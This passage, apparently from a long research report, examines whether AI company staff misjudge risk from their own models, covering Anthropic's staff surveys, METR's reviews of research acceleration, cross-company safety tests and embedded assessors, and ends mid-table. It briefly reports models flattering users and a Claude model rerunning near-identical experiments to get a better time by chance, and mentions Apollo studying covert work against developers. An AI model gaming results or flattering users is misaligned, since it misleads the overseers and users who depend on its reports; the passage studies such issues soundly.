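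Optimism did not affect every market. Koch's employees mostly bet on outside events such as commodity prices and elections, and their forecasts were well calibrated from the start. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that traders in Ford's markets on weekly car sales overreacted to news, but do not list optimism among the traders' errors. These traders saw the results of their forecasts within weeks, which may have limited wishful thinking.

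In Google's internal prediction markets, the people closest to a project were the most optimistic about it. Team members and their friends made about 10% of trades and tended to bet on success, but they neither gained nor lost money consistently, perhaps because their knowledge of the project roughly offset their optimism. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money.

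New employees were also on the optimistic side, according to *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the Google markets. If working at Google had steadily made people more optimistic, the longest-serving staff should have been the most optimistic. The opposite pattern fits Van den Steen's account of choice, in which people join the company they overrate most and then learn from experience. It would also appear if optimists left sooner, or if Google's growing fame attracted more optimistic recruits each year.

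Cowgill and colleagues also found that traders were more optimistic on days when Google's share price rose. Selection into the company can hardly explain this, because the workforce barely changes from one day to the next. Good news about the company, or about employees' own wealth, seems to have made them more optimistic about unrelated projects. The rise in share price could also have reflected real information about Google's prospects, but then the extra optimism should not have made the forecasts less accurate. Different people may also have traded on days when the price rose. The markets therefore contain signs of both selection and an effect of working at Google, but they don't show how much of the bias came from each.

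By the end of the period studied, the optimism in Google's prices had disappeared. Ford ended its feature markets too early to show whether the same would have happened there. Prices at Google improved because experienced traders bet against the optimists, and because people who had traded badly tended to trade less. Some traders probably learned to make better forecasts, but others may have stayed optimistic and stopped betting. A correct price is no evidence that the average employee had become realistic, especially since engineers and quantitative staff were overrepresented among the traders (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, the shorter published version of the earlier paper).

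Some of the optimism may also have been insincere. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that employees might bet on their own project to impress managers, since Google displayed the prices on its internal home page. But staff were also willing to bet heavily against a plan to hire a senior executive, which Google had failed to do for six quarters. A Google leader joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then explained how the company had changed the plan, and Google made the hire that quarter.

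### How AI companies differ

AI leaders talk about catastrophe much more openly than people expect from the leaders of a company selling a product. At the nuclear plant, staff who trusted top management tended to believe the plant was safe. At Anthropic, trust in the leaders could lead staff to see more risk in the world but less from the company's own models. The weapons laboratories are a better comparison than the chemical industry, because their staff also saw more danger in the world and less in their own work.

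AI companies also have no record of catastrophes to check their staff's predictions against. Experts can disagree even when they have a large body of evidence. When Slovic and colleagues gave British toxicologists a summary of four animal studies of one chemical, only 8 of the 312 agreed with the official expert panel on all four. Google's traders found out within months whether they had been too hopeful, and those who were wrong lost their play money, but an AI researcher who underestimates the chance of extinction gets no such correction. Smaller failures provide some feedback, but a good record of predicting them is weak evidence of good judgment about much more capable models.

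The hazard also falls on different people. The workers in Akerlof and Dickens' example deceived themselves about injuries that only they would suffer, and their employer paid them for the danger. If an AI company's staff underestimate the chance of a global catastrophe, the error is more serious because people who never agreed to the risk and earn nothing from it will suffer too. But the shared risk makes it easier to compare the answers of staff and outsiders. Reactor workers and city dwellers can honestly give different answers about the risk to themselves because they face different doses of radiation. AI staff and outsiders face the same chance of human extinction, so differences in exposure can't explain why they give different answers to the same question about it.

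## How staff judge their own company's models

Besides forecasting catastrophes, AI company staff judge what their employer's current models can do, and outsiders can check some of those judgments. The most detailed record comes from Anthropic, which has asked small groups of its researchers whether a new Claude model could do a junior colleague's job.

Anthropic asks its staff to judge its models because its safety policy treats AI that can speed up AI research as a warning sign. Such a model could help build its successor, leaving people less time to notice problems. The company used to rule this out with automated tests, because a low score showed that a model lacked skills a researcher needs. But by November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed most of the tests, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) that they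 were no longer useful for this purpose. Anthropic then had to rely more on staff opinion.

### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, then estimated how much more productive it made them and answered whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. The company would treat the danger as ruled out if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Both conditions held. It put similar questions to staff about its next two major models:

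| Model | Staff asked | Worrying first answers | After follow-up | Average reported productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | None thought it had crossed the threshold | 3.2 times normal (median 2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 5 did not choose the most reassuring option | None, but 1 never answered directly | 2.5 times normal |
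| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 said it was already a replacement, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | No follow-up | About 4 times normal |

Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, yet the share of worrying answers barely changed, from 31% to 28%. The groups were too small for this comparison to show much. If five of 18 randomly chosen researchers hold a view, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all researchers who hold it runs from about 10% to 53%. These groups were also not random, and heavy users of Claude Code probably think better of Claude's abilities than their colleagues do.

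The Opus 4.6 survey is the most revealing because METR, the independent evaluator, saw the questions. Anthropic contacted the five people whose answers implied higher risk and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or rated the model lower after reconsidering. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

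Following up only with staff who gave worrying answers can bias a survey's result even if nobody pressures them. Suppose 4 of 16 researchers think the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six researchers then say the model meets the threshold, three of them by mistake. Follow-up conversations correct those three mistakes, but nobody contacts the researcher who mistakenly said the model doesn't meet it, so the final count is three when it should be four.

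The survey's wording also favoured reassuring answers. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A researcher who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% therefore had to choose the same answer. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option close to "very unlikely", such as a chance below 1%.

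METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. So the staff's answer was probably right, although the survey was a poor way to establish it. METR had no reason to think the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

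### Two kinds of optimism

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic skipped the clarifying follow-up conversation but wrote that it suspected one would have lowered the worrying numbers, as it had the time before. The company treated worrying answers as likely misunderstandings and apparently did not ask how many of the reassuring answers were misunderstandings too.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. To support this judgment, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user kept finding errors in a tutorial Claude had written, even after asking it to check its facts. In another, Claude ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a better time by chance. These examples make the judgment easier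 to believe, but a reader can't tell how typical they are.

Staff can also overestimate a model's abilities, which makes it look more dangerous. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some employees said it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or that the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. Pride in Claude as a product raises estimates of its ability and, in this case, of its risk. Confidence in Claude's safety lowers estimates of its risk. A survey of ability estimates alone can't separate the two effects.

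Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the impressive claims introduced some bias. That check would have missed cases where Claude contributed more than anyone realised. Anthropic had also interviewed the researchers behind its recent advances, who confirmed that AI had not helped significantly. They knew the work best, but people who make a discovery also have a reason to credit themselves.

Self-reported productivity is no more reliable. On the forum LessWrong, wunan started a discussion about figures matching those in the Opus 4.5 survey. One critic suspected that heavy users had exaggerated, but thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence against a dramatic speed-up in the near future. Another did not believe the figures at all and cited METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had worked 19% slower. The trial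 used tools from early 2025, so it is better evidence that people misjudge their own speed than that current tools slow them down.

Code volume offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate that, if each line was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The estimate makes a real gain more plausible but doesn't confirm the fourfold gain that staff reported.

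### What the August report left out

By the summer of 2026 the main question was whether Claude was speeding up the whole company, rather than whether it could replace one researcher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July. The threshold requires that Anthropic see, or expect to see, its models improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

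In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR read a more detailed private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's own leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

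The public wording was therefore more reassuring than the private analysis. This is weak evidence of undue optimism among staff, because the people who wrote the private version stated how close the company was. If they had deceived themselves, their version should have been as reassuring as the public one. The difference looks more like the company's choice about what to tell outsiders. Authors, reviewers and executives work on a risk report, and the rest of the staff are not polled on its conclusions.

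Other parts of the same report were less flattering. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap of about eleven months in its bioweapon safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the company had revealed a lot voluntarily, provided it had not silently left out the worst.

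METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR doubted Anthropic's conclusion about speed, and found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR published a second document on the same day. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

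| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, even though they work with the same models and share a commitment to the company's mission.

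In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That figure allows a rough test of an earlier reassurance from the company. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic accepted that staff felt about four times as productive but estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, put the necessary gain at about tenfold. The staff average is slightly above Cotra's estimate but well below Anthropic's.

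Suppose the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity:

pace = productivity gain^e

If a 40-fold gain doubles the pace, e is about 0.19, and a 12-fold gain should multiply the pace by 1.6. If a tenfold gain is enough to double it, e is 0.30, and a 12-fold gain should multiply the pace by 2.1. METR's figures imply a factor of about 1.8 from AI alone, since 80% of a doubling adds 0.8, and this is roughly halfway between the two. Anthropic's reassurance may have been somewhat too strong, but these numbers are not enough to establish that, especially since the 12-fold figure comes from an emoji poll of employees.

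Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including algorithmic progress estimates and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, but the redactions might hide commercial secrets, embarrassing figures, or both. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

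METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. These pressures would tend to make METR too lenient towards Anthropic, so its criticism of the August report is more credible than its agreement that the risk was low.

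Some outsiders had made larger errors than Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in its card for Claude Opus 5.5. If METR is right, Anthropic understated the acceleration but was still closer to the truth than a well-informed critic. Greenblatt did not have the company's data, so the difference is better evidence of the value of inside information than of anyone's bias. Averaging Anthropic's estimate with outside forecasts to correct it would have made it less accurate.

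### Meeting a threshold in advance

In early November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's documents came out, Anthropic filed another amendment stating that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

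Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy also covers progress that the company expects, so Anthropic was following its own rule. A company that always interpreted the evidence in its own favour could have waited for more data.

But the explanation was also convenient for Anthropic, because basing the decision on future progress let it declare the threshold met without conceding that the July models had crossed it. METR thought it plausible that they had, while the August report had denied it. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. The timing doesn't settle why Anthropic changed its position. METR's criticism may have forced the change, or the same internal data may have persuaded both organizations.

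It is also unclear which answer would have served the company's interests. A slower pace makes the models look easier to control, but a faster one could appeal to investors in a company that was about to sell shares. An outsider therefore can't treat a high or low number as evidence that those interests influenced the answer.

### Dangerous later, safe for now

Individual employees seldom give separate estimates for today's models and for AI in general. Evan Hubinger did so in September 2026, when he responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and called the risk from present models low.

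Commitment to a safety-branded company should produce this combination, but someone who had thought carefully about how the danger grows would say the same. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years can be very low at first. If it is 0.01% this year and doubles every year, it comes to just under 10% over the decade, with about half of that in the final year. Spread evenly, it would be about 1% a year, which few people would call low. Hubinger has good reason to expect a steep rise, because he fears systems far more capable than today's.

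METR's review gives the second interpretation some support, because an outside body with access to private evidence also rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. However, the review covered only the danger from automated research. Hubinger's "low" would also have been more useful as a number, because one reader may take it to mean one in a million and another one in a hundred, and nobody can later show that either reading was wrong.

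The two interpretations lead to different predictions. Someone who honestly separates present from future systems should also call a rival's current models low-risk if they are about as capable and as well guarded, while someone protecting an employer should judge them more harshly. An honest forecaster's risk estimate should also rise as the feared systems get closer, whereas a biased forecaster can keep attributing the danger to the next generation of models. Anthropic's official rating rose from very low to low between February and August, but this was not Hubinger's own rating.

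### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

When one employee gives an opinion of one company's models, readers can't tell whether it reflects loyalty or accuracy. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a proper comparison by running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off. Both published their results that August. Anthropic compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI compared the two Claude models with several of its own.

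| Tester | Found in the other company's models | Found in its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as Claude or better overall; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse | Claude told users what they wanted to hear too often, a fault it shared with every OpenAI model except o3 |
| OpenAI | Claude was very good at putting developers' instructions before users' conflicting ones, but declined up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy | o3 and o4-mini answered more of those questions but invented more answers; they resisted attempts to get round their safeguards better than Claude did |

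Each company found something its rival did better. The most striking result is that Anthropic staff, who joined the company for its safety work, reported that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models.

Home bias is how much safer staff rate their own company's models than their general strictness and the models' general standing would predict. It can be measured when staff at two companies rate both companies' models. Suppose that Company A's staff give their own model 7 out of 10 for safety and Company B's model 5, while Company B's staff give both models 6. A's staff favour their own model by 2 points and B's staff by 0, so the average home bias is 1 point. If A's model really is safer, that raises A's figure and lowers B's by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. Strictness doesn't affect it either, because strict staff mark both models down equally.

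Nobody can do this calculation with the 2025 results, because the companies used different tests and did not score them on a common scale. The results don't suggest a large bias towards a company's own models, but there could still be a small one. Staff could favour their own models by choosing tests similar to what the models were trained on. They could also make their own models look worse, because they know the models' weaknesses and build tests to probe them. Courtesy may also have affected the results, because each company knew that the other was about to publish.

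Most of the scores also measured what the models did, which leaves less room for loyalty to affect the results than asking staff how safe the models seem. An employee might accurately report a rival's good score and still believe the rival's models are more dangerous. The exercise did not include a survey of what staff at either company expected to find. Neither company appears to have published a second exchange, and both have since replaced the models tested in the first with far more capable ones.

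## Separating selection, persuasion and inside knowledge

Researchers would have to study both staff and outsiders, most of them more than once, to learn why the two groups give different answers about risk. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 cannot explain the difference because they did not study people.

### The parts of the gap

The gap between staff and outsiders is a sum of two parts:

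gap = (what staff would have believed anyway − what outsiders believe) + change caused by joining

The first part is the selection effect. "Anyway" means in a world where the same people had taken other jobs, which nobody can observe. The second part splits again:

change caused by joining = change from knowledge + change from motive

Knowledge includes test results and any argument from a colleague that would also convince a neutral listener. Motive is everything else, such as money, loyalty and the wish to agree with colleagues.

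Imagine that outsiders put the risk of serious harm from a company's new model at 6%, while its staff put it at 2%. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Selection | Knowledge | Motive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer people took the jobs | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Staff have seen good test results | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Staff are defending their work | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Worried people joined, and both knowledge and motive calmed them | +2 | −3 | −3 | −4 |

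A single survey gives only the last column. A bigger survey would measure the −4 more precisely but wouldn't show what caused it. That matters because outsiders should lower their estimate from 6% to 2% if staff have seen good test results, but keep it at 6% if staff are defending their work.

Knowing how long staff have worked at the company only partly helps to separate selection from persuasion and inside knowledge. If long-serving staff give lower estimates of AI risk than newcomers, working there may have made them less worried, the more worried staff may have left, or the company may have hired less worried people in its early years.

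### Asking before and after

The most direct remedy is to question applicants before they know whether they have the job, then again after one year and two. Researchers would also have to follow the applicants who didn't join, because a new model or a public scandal can change everyone's mind. Invented figures for the risk from one company's models show why:

| Applicants | At application | Two years later | Change |
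|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 4% | 3% | −1 |
| Did not join | 5% | 7% | +2 |

The effect of joining is −1 − 2 = −3 points, so the final gap of 4 points consists of 1 point from selection and 3 points from the job. A study that followed only the recruits would have estimated the effect at −1 point.

This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed their minds equally if neither had joined. That assumption is wrong if the recruits were already becoming less worried. Applicants may also write what they think the employer wants to read, so a university should collect the answers and keep them from the company. The university would have to keep surveying people who quit, or their departures would look like changes of mind. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. A large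 company that doubles every year hires that many people within weeks, though many of them would refuse to take part.

Carlsmith has in effect begun a one-person version. Before starting at Anthropic, he wrote that a time might come when the company should drop out of the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would do so. Asking him again now would be informative. But he had already accepted the job when he published the essay, and he had shown it to Anthropic's communications staff. He also gave his estimate of world risk only as "double-digit", so it could fall from 60% to 12% without contradicting what he wrote. Lukas Finnveden, who worked on similar questions at Open Philanthropy, left for the non-profit Redwood Research the same year. He would make a rough comparison, though two people can't establish much.

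### People who nearly took the same job

Applicants rejected partly by chance can be a better comparison group. If a company makes an offer to every applicant who scores above 70 out of 100, a person who scored 71 probably resembles one who scored 69. A later difference in their beliefs should come mostly from the job.

Some people above the line will turn the offer down, and some below it will get in later. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in beliefs by the difference in the share who joined. If people just above the line end up 1.1 points less worried, and 60% of them joined compared with 5% of those just below, joining lowers worry by 1.1 ÷ 0.55 = 2 points.

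This design requires a company that hires by score, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said that it does. The design fails if interviewers can raise a candidate's score from just below the cutoff to just above it because the candidate seems to fit in. It also can't measure the effect on star recruits, who score far above the cutoff. Many rejected applicants will join a competitor that influences them too, so comparing them with the people hired won't isolate the first company's influence.

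People who decline offers are easier to find, since the company has a list of them. They passed the same company filter as the people who accept, so any difference in belief on the day of the offer comes from the applicants' own choice. Comparing the two groups is therefore an easy way to test the two-belief model of hiring, which predicts that they will differ widely on whether the company does good and much less on world risk. The comparison is a weaker measure of how the job changes people. Those who accept have a decision to defend, as do those who turned down a lot of money on principle, so the two groups' beliefs could diverge even if working at the company changed nobody's mind.

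### Following people who change employers

An engineer who moves from Company A to Company B keeps the same temperament. If researchers had asked her every few months to rate both companies' models, they could see how the move affected her ratings.

This design has an advantage over the others because knowledge and loyalty should fade at different speeds. When the engineer joins Company B, her knowledge of Company A's safeguards is still current, and it takes months to go out of date. If her estimate of the risk from A's models jumps from 2% to 5% within two weeks, a change of loyalty is the more likely cause, whereas a gradual rise over a year would fit outdated knowledge better. Her estimate may also rise because she feels freer to say what she always thought, so researchers would need to have promised her anonymity from the start.

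People often leave because they have already changed their minds, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI. Researchers therefore need to survey people several times before they move, and to include people moving in both directions. Eight engineers leave OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who goes the other way, so the group moving to OpenAI would be small.

Comparing staff who hold shares with staff who don't may not isolate motive. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one Anthropic employee said they had considered irrevocably giving away all their shares so that the company would have at least one person visibly free of the bias that comes from owning them. They decided it would make little difference because colleagues' shares would go to much the same charities, which left 99% of the altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If many colleagues feel the same, the comparison would show no bias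 even where a strong one existed.

### Betting on incidents

Unlike the other designs, internal prediction markets let researchers compare staff beliefs with what happened, as Google's markets did. Employees of an AI company could bet on whether outside testers will break a new model's safeguards within a week, or whether a model will get into a system it has no permission to enter. If staff give each of 50 unrelated incidents a 2% chance, they should expect one to occur. If five occur, staff were almost certainly too hopeful, because at a true risk of 2%, five or more would occur in only about one of every 300 such sets of incidents.

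A market doesn't show whether an error came from selection or motive, and no bet on extinction could ever pay out. Even large stakes may not buy candour. One common rule for rewarding forecasts deducts a penalty:

penalty = stake × (forecast − result)²

Suppose staff forecast an event and lose a share of a stake equal to the squared difference between their forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They lose least on average by stating what they believe, but misstating it slightly adds little to the loss. Someone who believes 10% and says 2% loses an additional (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064 of the stake on average, or $6.40 on a stake of $1,000. Many people would pay that to avoid alarming their manager, so anonymity probably encourages honesty more than money does.

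An employee whose savings are in company shares might also bet on an incident as insurance, which would push the price above the probability anyone believes. The company would also have to bar anyone who could cause the incident from betting, and a leaked price implying a 15% chance of a serious failure would be awkward for a company selling shares to the public.

### Rating each other's models

All these studies would take a year or more, except the comparison on the day of an offer. A faster one asks the staff of two companies for the probability that each company's current models cause serious harm:

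| | A's models | B's models |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 2% | 6% |
| Staff of B | 5% | 3% |

Assume that each answer is the model's danger plus the rater's strictness, minus home bias when people rate their own company. Danger and strictness then cancel out, as they did with the marks out of 10, and home bias is half of what remains when the ratings of people's own models are subtracted from the ratings of their rivals':

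home bias = (6 + 5 − 2 − 3) ÷ 2 = 3 points

Adding 3 percentage points to each group's rating of its own models removes the disagreement, because both groups then rate A's models at 5% and B's at 6%.

But the figure of 3 is an average. A's staff could have a bias of 5 points and B's staff a bias of 1, which would make A's models the more dangerous ones. It is also unclear whether home bias subtracts points from the risk estimate or divides it. If it divides, the average factor is the square root of (6 × 5) ÷ (2 × 3), or about 2.2. For a model that deserves an estimate of 20%, staff would say 17% if the bias subtracts and 9% if it divides.

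Home bias is not necessarily an error either. Perhaps A's engineers know about a monitoring system that stops most accidents, B's engineers know about a different one, and neither group knows about the other's. Each would then be right about its own models and too pessimistic about its rival's, and the calculation would still give 3 points. Inside knowledge can also lower the measured home bias, because engineers know their own model's worst faults. A result of zero might therefore mean that this knowledge has offset a real bias.

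An outsider with the same access as the staff could separate the two. The assessor would write down an estimate for each company's models before going in, using public information, and another after seeing what the staff see:

| Assessor's estimate | A's models | B's models |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | 5% | 6% |
| After access | 3% | 4% |

The assessor is equally strict both times, so strictness doesn't affect the difference between the two estimates. In this example, inside information accounts for 2 of the 3 points of home bias, and motive probably accounts for the other one. The assessor has to give the second estimate before spending long enough at the company to absorb its outlook.

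### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

Both leading companies have recently given outside assessors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and says they should not own shares in a company they assess. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports that the six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team.

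OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) show:

| Assessor | Team and time | Subject | Limits on what it may publish |
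|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions of some sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

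*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

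In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo could not reach a verdict.

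Restricted access distorts measurements of home bias. An assessor who sees less than the staff will change their estimate too little, so the effect of the staff's inside knowledge will be mistaken for the effect of motive. OpenAI's assessors would probably make this mistake. METR's team at Anthropic is much better placed to avoid it. METR has also seen several companies from the inside, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

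METR's disagreement with Anthropic over whether the July models had crossed the early warning threshold is already a small piece of evidence. METR had seen much of the company's internal data, so a lack of information can't easily explain all the difference. But METR also found that much of the evidence on research speed could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Two careful people could differ by a point or two on such evidence without having a motive to.

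METR's independence is in dispute. It refuses donations even from individual employees of frontier companies. But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial audits would probably require METR to step aside.

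The ties between assessors and staff matter most for selection. Joe Benton went from Anthropic to METR, and Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, did research at Open Philanthropy alongside Carlsmith, now at Anthropic. Assessors from the same circle as the staff can show how owning shares and drawing a salary affect judgment, but not whether the whole circle was already wrong. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's people probably come from a different pool, but they may know less about AI. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

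Nobody appears to have asked embedded assessors and company staff to estimate the same probabilities. Doing so would take little effort, and a percentage seldom reveals a trade secret, so companies could allow the estimates to be released even when they redact the evidence behind them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for assessors to verify or refute. OpenAI's staff could record now how likely they think Apollo is to verify each claim in its pilot, and how likely it is to be unable to tell.

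### Using staff estimates now

A risk analyst with a report due next month can't wait for any of this, but can still collect staff estimates in a form that will be useful later. The analyst should record each person's employer, team and years of service, and ask for separate estimates of world risk, own-model risk and the risk from a rival's comparable model. The question about the rival's model makes the cross-rating possible. Staff should answer with numbers rather than broad bands like those in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6.

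The analyst should then report results by group. Pooling 40 employees with 10 outsiders produces an estimate that mostly reflects the employees, and a reader who sees only the total can't separate the two groups' results. Very small groups should be merged, because colleagues could otherwise work out who said what.

No one has measured home bias at an AI company, so the analyst has to assume a range and see whether the conclusion survives. In this invented case, staff put the risk from a model at 2%, outsiders put it at 5%, each group gets half the weight, and the company has promised extra safeguards at 4% or above:

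| Assumed home bias | Corrected staff estimate | Combined estimate | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | 3.5% | No |
| 1 point | 3% | 4% | Yes |
| 2 points | 4% | 4.5% | Yes |
| 3 points | 5% | 5% | Yes |

The report should state that a bias of just one point reverses the decision. If the company had set its limit at 10%, no bias in the table would change the decision.

Many insiders would object that corrections of this kind throw away the best-informed judges. They have a point, as another invented case shows. Forty employees share a bias that makes their estimates 2 points too low. Forty outsiders lack the same inside information, which makes theirs 3 points too high. Everyone also makes individual errors with a standard deviation of 3 points:

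| | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average of 40 |
|---|---|---|
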